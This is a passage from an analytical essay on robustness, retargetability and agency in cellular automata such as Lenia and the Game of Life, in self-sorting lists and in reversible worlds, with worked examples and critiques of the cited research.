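The guided search found 13 times as many robust moving patterns as the random search, but two of its ten repetitions produced 183 of the 261, and one produced none. Of the moving patterns from guided search, 54% passed the robustness test, compared with 67% from random search. So this test alone doesn't show that selection made the typical moving pattern more robust. The patterns from random search were also slower, which may have helped them survive fixed obstacles.

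The advantage of guided search is clearer in tests that were not part of the training. Hamon and colleagues compared the ten best patterns from each search with ten that people had found by hand in earlier work on Lenia. They chose the fastest patterns among obstacles whose robustness was above 0.95. These are the average survival rates:

| Disturbance | Guided search | Random search | Found by hand |
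|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fixed obstacles | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Obstacles moving one cell per step | 97% | 42% | 2% |
| Obstacles moving two cells per step | 71% | 13% | 0% |
| Pattern scaled down to 15% of its size | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Noise at the highest rate tested | 32% | 44% | 70% |

All three groups do well in the first row because they had already passed a similar test. The guided patterns handle moving obstacles much better, even though their training included none. With frequent noise, however, the patterns found by hand survive more often. Results vary widely within each group of ten, so the exact order is uncertain, but selection for one kind of disturbance clearly did not make the patterns robust to every other kind.

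The obstacles and the noise also test different things, because fixed and moving obstacles can be part of the starting state and the rule, which makes them embedded perturbations, whereas random noise is external. Hamon and colleagues also applied an external perturbation to a pattern itself. They deleted part of it by hand, and it recovered and changed direction.

### What does selection add?

An unselected pattern can show that robustness is possible without anyone aiming for it. Agnosiophobia is such a case, although the four patterns came from a catalogue of patterns people had already found worth keeping. We can't infer from this case how common robustness is or what produces it.

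Hamon and colleagues repeated their search without obstacles to investigate the cause. The resulting patterns were faster in open space but much less robust, especially against moving obstacles. They were less robust even when compared with patterns of equal speed, so training with obstacles improved robustness in a way that selecting for speed did not.

Selection also makes the claim of robustness harder to rig. The researchers fixed the test for survival, generated new arrangements of obstacles at random and counted the failures, rather than choosing contexts to suit each pattern.

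But the training target isn't necessarily the pattern's goal. The search rewarded reaching a certain position after 50 steps, whereas the later tests checked whether a coherent pattern remained after 2,000. The finished pattern doesn't stop at the position it was trained to reach. The survival test is also looser than Cool and colleagues' distance threshold, because a pattern can change form and still pass if it remains coherent.

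Neural cellular automata use the target more directly, because gradient descent trains the update rule, a small neural network, to make the cells form a chosen image. Hamon and colleagues cite earlier work by Alexander Mordvintsev and others in which the cells grow such an image and regrow it after damage. The property P is "the board closely matches this image", and the trainer chooses it in advance. Moving patterns are harder to train because cells must keep growing at the front while others die at the back, and a small change in the rule can upset this balance.

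### Lists that sort themselves

A list of numbers has a much simpler target than a Lenia pattern: ascending order. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, used sorting to model how cells arrange themselves in a developing body. Ordinary sorting programs control the whole list centrally. In their version, each number, which they call a cell, follows its own copy of a rule:

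- In bubble sort, a number compares itself with its neighbours and swaps places with one if the two are in the wrong order.
- In insertion sort, a number moves left past a larger neighbour once everything to its left is in order.
- In selection sort, a number tries to take the leftmost place. If a smaller number is already there, it tries the next place to the right, and so on.

Zhang and colleagues then made some numbers defective, or "frozen". A movable frozen number never starts a swap, but others can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is. None of the rules check whether a swap has worked or whether the list as a whole is getting closer to sorted.

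They measured the errors left at the end by counting the numbers that were smaller than the number immediately to their left. Each average comes from 100 runs:

| Frozen numbers | Bubble sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 movable | 0 | 2.24 |
| 2 movable | 0.8 | 4.36 |
| 3 movable | 2.64 | 13.24 |
| 1 immovable | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 immovable | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 immovable | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The versions without central control had fewer errors than the traditional ones. Bubble sort works best when the defects are movable frozen numbers, and selection sort works best when they are immovable.

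Part of this follows from the rules. In bubble sort, two neighbours can stay in the wrong order only if neither can start a swap or one of them can't be moved. If frozen numbers can still be moved by others, both neighbours must therefore be frozen. The final list then has no errors with one frozen number, at most one error with two, and at most two errors with three. The reported average for three frozen numbers is 2.64, which is above that limit, so either some runs stopped too early or the program differs from its description.

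An immovable number divides the list for bubble sort, because numbers can move only by swapping with their neighbours and so can't get past it. In this example, the 4 in brackets is immovable, and each side has sorted itself:

```
2  6  7  [4]  1  3  5
```

There are only two errors, the 4 after the 7 and the 1 after the 4, yet several numbers are on the wrong side. The error count makes bubble sort look more tolerant of this defect than it is. Selection sort can swap numbers over longer distances, so it can move them past the obstruction. Its average of 1.0 is about as good as possible with one immovable number, since the list can't be fully sorted unless that number happens to be in the right place.

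### Delayed gratification without a detour

Zhang and colleagues also report "delayed gratification", which they define as moving temporarily further from a goal to make progress later. They measure progress by sortedness, the percentage of numbers in the right order relative to the one before. When sortedness falls and then rises, their index of delayed gratification is the rise minus the fall, divided by the fall. A fall of two points followed by a rise of three gives an index of 0.5.

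For bubble sort, the average index rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Zhang and colleagues take these increases as evidence that the lists backtrack in response to defects and not just at random. Selection sort showed no clear trend.

However, bubble sort has a positive index even when there is nothing to get around. Four numbers are enough to show why:

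```
2 4 1 3     one error
2 1 4 3     two errors
1 2 4 3     one error
1 2 3 4     no errors
```

The first swap exchanges 4 and 1, which were in the wrong order, but it increases the number of errors from one to two. By the index, this looks like a step backward that allows later progress. If we instead count all pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours, every swap brings the list closer to being sorted: there are three such pairs at the start (2 and 1, 4 and 1, 4 and 3), then two, one and none.

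The same holds for every swap in bubble sort and insertion sort. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order corrects that pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so the number of pairs in the wrong order falls by exactly one. Frozen numbers prevent some swaps but never cause one in the wrong direction. A random list of 100 different numbers has 2,475 wrong pairs on average, so sorting it should take about that many swaps. The measured averages were 2,449 for bubble sort and 2,483 for insertion sort.

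So these two rules never take a detour in this sense. The index changes with the number of defects, but that shows only that defects alter how sortedness rises and falls along the way. The argument doesn't settle whether selection sort takes detours, because there numbers can jump over others and may move to a different place when a frozen number occupies their target place.

This supports a deflationary reading of the experiment. Sorting has a known target, and a rule that only removes wrong pairs must eventually reach it if nothing blocks the necessary swaps. The number of wrong pairs is like the height of a marble in a bowl. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston similarly suggests treating sorting as a process that minimises an energy function. He thinks one could also describe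 it in terms of beliefs and inference, but wouldn't need to in order to simulate it.

Sorting is just as robust under the deflationary reading. When no numbers are frozen, every starting order of 100 different numbers leads to the same final order. If every order is equally likely by default, that is about 525 bits of optimisation on Yudkowsky's measure. The score is high because 100 numbers can be arranged in so many ways, even though the rule only has to compare neighbours. A simple process can therefore reach a narrow target from a large basin.

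Zhang and colleagues can accept this, since they use "goal" for any target state that a system has some ability to reach despite a range of challenges. They say that everything the lists do follows from the rules. Their stronger claim is that familiar rules can have abilities that nobody wrote into them. For delayed gratification in bubble sort, that claim depends heavily on how one measures progress.

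### Clusters that nobody programmed

A second experiment, in which some numbers in a list follow one rule and the rest follow another, supports the claim better. Neither rule takes into account which rule a number's neighbours follow. At the start, a number has a 50% chance of being next to one with the same rule. In lists that mix bubble sort and selection sort, this figure rose to 72% during sorting, compared with a peak of 65% in a control experiment, then fell back to 50% as the list became sorted.

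Hall (2026) critically discusses the sorting work in *Ep 259* of his podcast ToKCast. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a listener called vladiim objects that giving each number its own rule turns the experiment into a study of many interacting parts, and that simple local rules can produce unexpected patterns, as has long been known. This is a fair objection to describing the clusters as a hidden ability of the original sorting programs. But Zhang and colleagues disclose that they replaced central control, and they found delayed gratification in the traditional versions too.

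In the podcast with Friston, Levin asks whether numbers might prefer neighbours with the same rule because such neighbours are more predictable. The paper offers a simpler explanation. Selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps as bubble sort, so numbers that follow it may reach their places sooner and gather there until the others reach theirs.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with lists in which each value occurred ten times. Equal numbers can stay in any order, so sorting no longer has to break up the clusters. In the mixture of bubble sort and selection sort, 65% of neighbours still followed the same rule at the end. Clusters form but don't last when all values are different, whereas they can last when values repeat, although neither rule includes anything about clustering.

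## What is impossible or undecidable under fixed rules?

Most of the results on gliders, Lenia patterns and self-sorting lists came from experiments. At the end of *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar also ask for theorems, including some about which combinations of a context set C and a property P no pattern can satisfy. Kennaway's symmetry argument about Flint's control question already proves one such impossibility, that no corner pattern can produce a smiley face from every filling of the grid. More general limits depend on whether two different states can lead to the same next state under the rule.

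### Reversible rules

A rule is reversible if every state has exactly one predecessor, so that the world can also be run backwards. Life is not reversible, because a board with one live cell and an empty board both lead to the empty board. The toy rule "add one, and go from 9 back to 0" on the numbers 0 to 9 is reversible, but the other toy rule on those numbers, "halve and round down", is not.

The following two arguments are not from Krakovna and Kumar's post. The first is a counting bound. Under a reversible rule, each state has at most one predecessor, so different starting states lead to different states at every later step. At any given step, therefore, at most |P| starting states can have led into P, where |P| is the number of states in P.

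Under a reversible rule, no eater can absorb a glider and then be alone on the board. An eater is a still life, so it is its own predecessor. Each state has only one predecessor under a reversible rule, so a board with both the eater and a glider can't lead to the eater alone.

The bound also limits what a pattern of a given size can do on a finite board of N two-state cells. If the mask covers M cells, there are 2^(N−M) ways to fill the rest. For p to bring all of them into P at the same step, P must contain at least 2^(N−M) of the 2^N possible boards. On Yudkowsky's measure with all boards equally likely, hitting P then scores at most M bits. Flint's corner has 10⁴⁰ cells, so the limit is 10⁴⁰ bits, but a face that determined only a thousandth of the cells in his grid would need 10⁵⁷. So under a reversible rule, the answer to his question would be no. It would still be no if p had to succeed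 for only 1% of the fillings, because that would raise the limit by less than seven bits.

The bound applies to one step at a time, but a pattern may achieve P at different steps in different contexts. Under "add one", all ten numbers eventually reach 0, but none stays there. The second argument shows that in a finite reversible world, a trajectory can stay in P permanently only if it has never been outside P. Every trajectory in such a world is a cycle, because it must eventually repeat a state, and the first state to recur must be the starting state, since any other would have two predecessors. If a trajectory stays in P from some step on, it still passes through its whole cycle after that step, so the whole cycle lies in P.

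We can watch this happen in a reversible version of Life, in which the next board depends on the last two. Apply the ordinary rule to the current board, then flip every cell that was alive on the board before it. Here is a block with one cell missing, after an empty board at step 0:

```
step   0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7

       ..   O.   OO   .O   OO   O.   ..   O.
       ..   OO   OO   ..   OO   OO   ..   OO
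```

In ordinary Life, the block would regain its fourth cell and keep it. Here it regains the cell at step 2 but loses the other three at step 3. Steps 6 and 7 repeat steps 0 and 1, including the damage.

### The case for studying reversible worlds

Altair (2022), in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, argues that researchers should use reversible automata more. In Life, objects often vanish, most collisions destroy both parties, and there is no obvious counterpart to the conservation of energy or momentum. Altair thinks a reversible rule would remove most of these oddities. Our universe seems to follow a reversible rule, at least to an extremely good approximation, so we might learn more from reversible automata about how optimisation works in our universe. He names Critters, the billiard ball computer and the Single Rotation Rule as interesting examples.

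He also shows how reversibility makes some facts easy to prove. If two spaceships collide on an infinite, otherwise empty board, some live cells must eventually leave the area of the collision. If they all stayed inside it, only finitely many boards would be possible from then on. Because the rule is reversible, the trajectory would then be a cycle and would have to return to the two spaceships approaching from outside the area, which contradicts the assumption that all live cells stay inside.

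In the comments, Altair says that long-term optimisation is impossible in a finite reversible world because the trajectory visits all accessible states equally often. A reader replied that whoever chooses the initial state also chooses which states are accessible. Both points seem right to me. One can choose p to select a cycle that lies entirely within P, but then the starting state is already in P and the pattern has nothing to correct. The long term can also be very long, since a board of 100 cells has about 10³⁰ states. A trajectory might enter P and stay there for longer than anyone could watch.

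The cycle argument fails on an infinite board. For example, in an endless row where every cell copies its left neighbour at each step, the rule is reversible, yet any finite group of live cells eventually leaves a given stretch of the row for good. The trajectory therefore fixes the property "this stretch is empty". The differences between the starting rows still exist further to the right, where the property places no condition on the cells. A rule can thus bring many contexts into a narrow target and keep them there either by erasing the differences between them, as Life's rule does, or by moving those differences outside the region that P describes.

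### Where the observer draws the edge

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, applies the same reasoning to physics. When a system pursues a goal, many initial states lead to the same final state, as when a football from anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. We can no longer tell from the final state where the ball started. Since the laws of physics are ultimately reversible, that information must have gone elsewhere.

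Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that guards a hole between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. Wherever the molecules start, they all end up on the left, so an observer who looks only at the gas could say that it has the goal of shrinking. But the demon has to record what it learns about each molecule. If the observer counts the demon's memory as part of the system, the system still holds every detail of its starting state, so no states have merged. When the memory is full, the demon has to erase it, which takes energy and passes the information to the surroundings. Samengo concludes that any system that keeps reaching its goal needs a supply of order and an outlet for waste, which amounts to a metabolism in a broad sense.

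Sorting 100 different numbers, for example, discards the record of their original order, about 525 bits. A reversible computer could still sort them, but it would have to keep those bits elsewhere in its memory.

On Samengo's account, the observer therefore creates the agent by choosing what to leave out. For example, we call the part that grows every spring the plant, but exclude the dirt it leaves behind in autumn. The counting bound implies that convergence requires an outlet. Samengo also claims the converse, that one can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls. This is a much weaker test, because it admits the marble in the bowl. Samengo accepts that even trivial cases qualify and adds, much like Dennett, that observers ascribe goals only where doing so helps them predict.

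The argument also explains why Heylighen's condition that a goal-directed system be far from equilibrium suits living bodies better than Life patterns. A body has to get rid of information about past disturbances, but an eater doesn't, because the rule of Life erases the glider without using energy.

### What no algorithm can decide

The counting bound doesn't apply to Life, because Life erases information, but Life has limits of another kind. Life patterns can carry out any computation, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no general algorithm can decide from a starting state whether Life will eventually die out or halt. This is a version of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

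Suppose we can always tell whether a given board is in P. On an infinite board, running a pattern then settles surprisingly little:

| Question | Can a run confirm a "yes"? | Can a run confirm a "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Does p achieve P from one context? | Yes, once the board enters P | Not in general |
| Does p fix P from one context? | Not in general | Not in general |
| Is p robust for P within an infinite set C? | Not in general | Not in general |

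The last question includes the totality problem, which is to decide whether a program halts on every possible input. Let p be a computer made of Life cells, let C contain one context for each input, and let P be the boards that show the computer has finished. Then p is robust for P within C exactly when its program halts on every input. Totality is harder than halting, in the sense that a device that solved every halting problem still couldn't decide it.

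For example, a program might halve a number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one, until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. If a starting number does reach 1, anyone can confirm it by running the program. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number reaches 1, and mathematicians have spent decades working on it.

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every pattern, but we can still prove things about particular ones. For the eater, we could cover infinitely many contexts at once because every glider on the correct lane passes through the same position. The encyclopedia also quotes a claim that Life is the most efficient simulation of its own behaviour. That can't be true of every board, since we can calculate, without simulating each step, that a lone glider will be 250,000 cells further along its diagonal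 after a million steps.

On a finite board of N cells, all three questions are decidable. There are only 2^N states, so a trajectory that hasn't entered P within 2^N steps never will. One can check whether it fixes P by following it into its loop and seeing whether every state there is in P. Testing every context can still be impractical. A block on a 10 by 10 board leaves 84 cells outside the mask, so there are 2^84 contexts. At a billion contexts per second, testing them all would take about 600 million years.

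### What sampling can establish

The practical alternative is to test randomly chosen contexts. If a pattern fails in a fraction f of contexts, it passes all of n independent tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once f exceeds roughly 3/n. If the pattern passes every test, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n.

By this standard, it would take 299 successes in a row to meet Flint's 99% version of the control question. Hamon and colleagues ran each Lenia pattern they tested 50 times. A pattern that survived all 50 runs could still have a failure rate of almost 6%, and one that survived 48 could have a rate of about 12%.

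Sampling never establishes strict robustness, which allows no failures. The bound also applies only to the distribution we drew the contexts from. The filling with a rotated copy of Flint's corner defeats every corner pattern, but nobody would ever find it by random sampling. Rare successes are also easy to miss. A sample of 1,000 random surroundings from Beer's experiment would have about an 87% chance of including none in which the wedge-shaped glider survives for more than ten steps.

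We also have to stop each run at some point. A run that enters P within the time limit is a definite success, but one that hasn't might still succeed later. We therefore estimate how often the pattern achieves P within the time limit.

### No rule classifies every majority

Some limits apply to the rule itself, whatever pattern it acts on. The majority task, also called density classification, uses a ring with an odd number of cells, each 0 or 1. The task is to find one local rule that turns every cell into 1 if the ring starts with more ones, and into 0 if it starts with more zeros.

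Either half is trivial by itself, because the rule "always become 1" gets every ring with a majority of ones right. The difficulty is to erase everything about the start except one fact, which no cell can see. Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state rule can do this on rings of all sizes. Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, in *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, give a short proof that also covers rules involving chance:

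1. Suppose a perfect rule exists, and that in one step it increases the number of ones on some ring where they are already in the majority.
2. Cut this ring open, line up many copies, and add enough zeros to give the zeros a slight majority. Close the line into a large ring.
3. In one step, nearly every copy gains at least one 1. Only a fixed number of cells near the joins can behave differently, so with enough copies the ones take over the majority.
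4. The rule must now turn every cell into 1, because any ring counts as a possible start. But the large ring started with more zeros, so the rule has made a mistake.
5. Similar arguments cover the other cases, so a perfect rule can never change the number of ones. It then can't turn a mixed ring into all ones or all zeros.

The following example illustrates the third step. Under the local majority rule, each cell takes the most common value among itself and its two neighbours, so 11101 becomes 11111 on a ring of five. Ten copies of 11101 followed by 31 zeros make a ring of 81 cells, of which 40 are ones. One update raises the number of ones to 49, so the majority changes from zeros to ones.

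Researchers usually test imperfect rules on a ring of 149 cells, with a neighbourhood of seven cells and 10,000 random starts. *Neutral Fitness Landscape in the Cellular Automata Majority Problem* (2008) gives about 86% as the best result then known, and *Gene Expression Programming* gives 86.0% for the best rule in its comparison. An older rule, designed by Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin for a different purpose, classifies 97% of densities correctly according to *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014). This figure is presumably higher because the starts were easier. If each cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, most rings are close to balanced, whereas an even spread of densities includes many rings with a clear majority.

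It isn't generally impossible for a local rule to work out a fact about the whole ring. *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet* (2024) reports that a single rule can determine whether the number of ones is odd or even, with each cell seeing four neighbours on either side. Majority also becomes solvable if we relax the conditions:

- Fukś (1997), in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, uses two rules in succession. The first moves each 1 to the right if the next cell is 0, which spreads the ones out without changing their number. The second is the local majority rule. Someone has to switch rules at the right time, so the solution isn't a single fixed rule.
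- Choosing between these two rules at random in each cell gives accuracy as close to 100% as one likes, but greater accuracy takes longer.
- Balbi, Perrot and colleagues (2026), in *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem*, allow long-range connections. In one of their networks, the first cell takes the majority of all cells, and each other cell copies the one before it. They also found networks in which no cell sees all the others, but don't yet know whether the number of connections per cell can stay bounded as the network grows.
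- On an infinite two-dimensional grid, Bušić and colleagues start each cell as 1 with a fixed probability and ask for the more likely value to take over. This works if each cell takes the majority of itself, its upper neighbour and its right-hand neighbour, because every finite island of the minority value then wears away. If each cell instead counts itself and all four side neighbours, a two-by-two square of ones among zeros never changes.

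The theorem only partly answers Krakovna and Kumar, who keep the rule fixed and vary the pattern. It shows that no two-state cellular automaton converges to the correct majority from every starting configuration. But it doesn't rule out a Life pattern that, in a certain class of contexts, counts the live cells and displays the result.

### Patterns that Life cannot produce late, or at all

For Life itself, the clearest examples of impossible pairs come from *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (Salo and Törmä, 2022). Besides their patch that has no predecessor except itself, Salo and Törmä found patterns that can occur only early in a trajectory. In 1972, Conway offered $50 for a pattern with a predecessor but no predecessor two steps back, and nobody found one until 2016. Salo and Törmä proved that for every n, some pattern can occur n steps after the start but no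 later.

The construction uses a still life that fills the whole plane with copies of a six-by-three tile. If you change one cell, the damage spreads left and right by one column per step, and nothing can contain it. You can therefore tell from its width how long ago it began. After 28 steps, the damage lies within a 397-by-503-cell pattern that can't occur at step 29 or later.

Such a pattern q can't be on the board after step n. A context that delays the candidate agent beyond step n therefore makes success impossible, and no trajectory can make the property "q is on the board" hold permanently.

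The patch that can be present later only if it was in the same place at step zero is even more restrictive. It has 584 cells, and the smallest still life that contains it has 306 live cells. Let P be the set of boards with this patch in a certain position. No pattern p is robust for P within a set C if C includes a context in which p and its surroundings don't already form the patch in that position. A single glider can destroy the patch, and no machine can rebuild it, so Cunningham's plan for a machine that replaces its damaged parts can't work for a machine that contains this patch.

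Salo and Törmä also build closed rings from the same material. If a ring is at least 22 cells thick, nothing can get in or out without permanently destroying part of it. While the ring is intact, its interior has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat itself. By placing Life computers inside such rings, they prove that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether any board that contains one given finite pattern can ever lead to a board that contains another. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists expect the hardest of those to take exponentially long. It can therefore be impractical to find out whether even one context leads from p to a given target, let alone whether all the contexts in C do.

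## What more than robustness would make a pattern an agent?

An eater and a person would both count as robust, even if we could find out exactly where every pattern is robust. The eater clears its lane of gliders from infinitely many starting boards, and a person who wants a cup of tea can make one in many kitchens. People who would call only one of them an agent have looked for the difference in how easily the goal can change, whether the system learns, and how it works inside.

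### Giving a pattern a new goal

Krakovna and Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines retargetability, another of Flint's three measures, as well as robustness. A pattern p is retargetable for a set G of properties if there is a context set C such that, for every property Pᵢ in G, a small change turns p into a pattern pᵢ that is robust for Pᵢ within C.

G is the set of possible goals, and C has to be the same for all of them. A pattern is more retargetable if G is larger or more interesting, if the changes are smaller, or if C is larger. Krakovna and Kumar suggest measuring a change by the number of cells that differ, by the area that contains them, or by the Kolmogorov complexity of the change.

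They give two examples. In one, p is a glider gun in the middle of the board, and Pᵢ is "there is a glider in quadrant i". Rotating the gun makes it fire into another quadrant. This changes dozens of cells but takes few words to describe, so it is small only in complexity. C contains still lifes that don't overlap with the gun or its line of fire in any of the four positions. (They also need to keep some distance, since a still life right next to the gun could wreck it.)

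In the other example, p is a Turing machine (a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) made of Life cells. If the machine doubles numbers, its goal is "the output tape shows 6" when the input tape has 3 on it, and "the output tape shows 8" when it has 4. Changing a short input is a small change by all three measures. If the machine gave the same output for every input, G would have only one member, so there would be no other goal to retarget the machine to.

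However, much simpler patterns also pass. A single glider can replace the gun:

```
.O.     .O.
..O     O..
OOO     OOO
```

The left glider travels down and to the right, and the right one travels down and to the left. They differ in two cells, and changing four or six cells sends the glider into the other two quadrants. The glider is therefore retargetable for the same four goals as the gun, although Krakovna and Kumar don't count it as an optimising system. The eater is also retargetable, because if we move it a few cells further along the lane of the approaching gliders, it still absorbs them and ends up alone in its new position. Only the requirement that the goals be "interesting" could exclude these cases, and nobody has defined that term.

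Turner and Tadepalli (2022) formalize a different notion, retargetability, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider procedures that take a parameter, such as a list of utilities, and choose an outcome with some probability. A procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some fixed rearrangement of the parameter makes B more likely than A whenever A was the more likely of the two before.

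For example, suppose the video-game character Pac-Man can either run into a ghost and die, or survive and eat a cherry or an apple. We assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order, and Pac-Man chooses the outcome with the highest utility. He chooses the ghost in two of the six possible orders and fruit in the other four. Each order that favours the ghost can be turned into two that favour fruit, by swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's. In general, if n such rearrangements turn orders that favour A into orders that favour B, and never produce the same order twice, then at least n times as many orders favour B as favour A. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that retargetable ways of training AI tend to produce systems that keep their options open, since such systems can reach more outcomes.

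This notion doesn't involve robustness. Turner and Tadepalli's definition includes a procedure that ignores the utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random, because such a procedure is always more likely to pick fruit than the ghost. Krakovna and Kumar's definition would exclude it, since a random choice doesn't reach any particular outcome every time. Neither definition separates agents from everything else, though Turner and Tadepalli don't claim that theirs does.

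### Can a pattern be both robust and retargetable?

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change can give a pattern a new goal, something in the context might make that change during the run. Their Turing machine, for instance, is not robust in contexts that alter its input. They leave open how serious the conflict is.

For some goals, we can prove that a robust pattern fails in some context outside C. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are robust for P₁ and P₂ within C, and a context c turns p₁ into p₂ partway through, so that the board is then the same as if p₂ had started in some context from C. The trajectory will achieve P₂. If P₁ and P₂ are stable and have no states in common, it can't also achieve P₁, because it would have to stay in both forever. So p₁ fails in c, and c can't belong to C because p₁ is robust within C.

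But the argument doesn't apply to the glider gun. A board can have gliders in two quadrants, so a gun that fires into one and is then turned towards another achieves both goals. For the Turing machine, the result depends on how we describe the goal. If a glider changes the input from 3 to 4 before the machine reads it, the machine fails to achieve the goal "the output tape shows 6". It still achieves "the output is twice the input" if it leaves the input on the tape.

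It also matters how often a context would change the goal without destroying the pattern. In Beer's experiment, the surroundings that destroyed the wedge-shaped glider outnumbered those that reversed it by nearly 400 to 1. In Life, a change that an experimenter can describe briefly may be very unlikely to result from a collision.

One reply to Krakovna and Kumar is that a pattern could shield the part that stores its goal. Their definition applies the small change before the run starts, so a shield against every later disturbance would not make the pattern less retargetable. C could then include contexts that would otherwise have altered the goal. But the rest of the pattern must still be able to read the goal. Salo and Törmä's thick rings would protect the goal while they remained intact, but nothing outside a ring could read it.

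A shield could instead have a lock that admits a new goal only after a particular signal, such as a specific sequence of gliders and gaps in 100 time slots. A random sequence would match it about once in 10³⁰ attempts. C would then have to exclude the contexts that send this signal, which are extremely rare in a random sample but easy to produce for anyone who knows the signal. This is still hypothetical in Life, where nobody has completed a pattern that can withstand even one glider from every direction.

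Neural cellular automata, whose update rule is a trained network, are a working example of both qualities. In *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022) trained a second network that turns a chosen goal into a list of numbers, which the system adds to the hidden values of all live cells at every step. In one experiment, the cells could change from any of ten emoji into any other. In another, they formed a salamander that could stay where it was or move up, down, left or right.

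Sudhakaran and colleagues trained the salamander on a 64 by 64 grid, then let a person steer it around a 192 by 192 grid. It kept its form for thousands of steps, on routes it had not been trained on. They also made cells randomly fail to update. When each cell had only a 75% chance of updating at each step, the salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape. At 25% to 50%, it lost some of its shape and moved only slightly in the right direction.

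The salamander is both retargetable and fairly robust because its goal comes from outside the grid, where no cell, and so no embedded perturbation, can alter it. But this also means that whoever steers the salamander chooses its goal.

### Steering an unfamiliar world

Kosoy, who reviewed Flint's essay, thinks it leaves out learning. On this view, an agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore learning, a spreading infection and runaway global warming also count as optimising systems.

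The context definition already includes part of this. We choose p first, and it must then succeed in every context in C. Designing a separate pattern for each context would be much easier. The contexts all follow the rule of Life, but they can contain different machinery, so the same action can have different effects in each.

A large C doesn't require learning if one fixed response works everywhere. The eater succeeds in infinitely many contexts because the same reaction destroys every glider on its lane. The need for learning depends on whether different contexts require different responses and whether the pattern has to find out which one it needs.

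Suppose each context contains 100 locked boxes that all open with the same ten-digit binary code, which varies between contexts. A machine that tries every code on every box may need 102,400 attempts. A machine that remembers the code that opened the first box needs at most 1,024 attempts for that box and 99 for the others, or 1,123 in total. Both are robust for "all the boxes are open", because the definition sets no time limit.

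We can express the difference by adding to each context a disturbance that destroys the machine after 2,000 attempts. Only the machine with a memory is then certain to succeed. If a single wrong code destroyed everything, even learning wouldn't help, and no pattern without a clue to the code could succeed in all the contexts. So C can express the need for learning if we choose the contexts for that purpose, but we can infer little about that need from the number of contexts alone.

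### Would a solution to the control question have to be an AI?

Flint's control question is whether a small pattern could turn a huge random board into a chosen picture. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, he also proposes the AI hypothesis, that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through "perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like".

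An exploding star also affects a region much larger than itself. Flint excludes it by requiring that the pattern be able to arrange the region into any shape with a short description, such as a smiley face. This is a form of retargetability, which an exploding star lacks. Flint suggests that if the hypothesis is true, we could define AI by this kind of influence. We would not need to identify a system's inputs and outputs, which measures of intelligence usually require.

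A reader objected that random Life boards are too uniform to require intelligence. Once settled, they consist mostly of the same few small objects, so one method of clearing them should work everywhere. Finding the method might take a lot of intelligence, but the designer could then build it into the starting pattern, which would only have to carry it out. Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet a small device that rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. The reader answered that our universe is uniform only at the largest scales. At smaller scales, it contains things as different as stars and raindrops, whereas a settled Life board has small debris but no structures of intermediate size.

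The objection seems strong for Flint's 99% version, where the pattern may fail on unusual boards. A typical grid of 10⁶⁰ cells will still contain many rarer objects, but a colony of simple machines that replaces its losses could perhaps cope with them. If such a colony drew the face by following a fixed programme, it would be a counterexample to the hypothesis, unless tracking its position and detecting debris already counted as "recognizably AI-like". Nobody has built a solution of any kind, so the hypothesis can't yet be checked against one.

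### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

A more general form of Flint's hypothesis, which doesn't mention size, is that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Dovetail, a group working on agent foundations, describes this conjecture on its page *Agent structure problem*. Garrabrant wrote a short post about it in 2019, and John Wentworth developed it in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). Wentworth said that a disproof should show that nothing basically like the claim is true.

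In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) proposes that agent-like structure has three parts: a model of the world that the system updates from its observations, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to select among those results. He considers running a policy, meaning any procedure that receives observations and produces actions, in many environments. He asks whether the policies that do well in all of them must contain these parts.

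An obvious counterexample is a lookup table like the one in Shah's noughts-and-crosses case, which lists an action for every possible history of observations. Altair suggests two ways to exclude such tables:

- Limit the length of the policy's description. With two possible observations per step, a table needs about a million rows for histories of 20 steps and about 10³⁰ for histories of 100.
- Add more environments. A finite table will eventually meet histories that it doesn't list, whereas a policy that works out what to do may still succeed.

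In Life, the size of the pattern is the first limit on a lookup table. The corner in Flint's control question has 10⁴⁰ cells. Even if each row of the table took up only one cell, the table could cover just over 130 yes-or-no observations, while the run lasts 10⁶⁰ steps.

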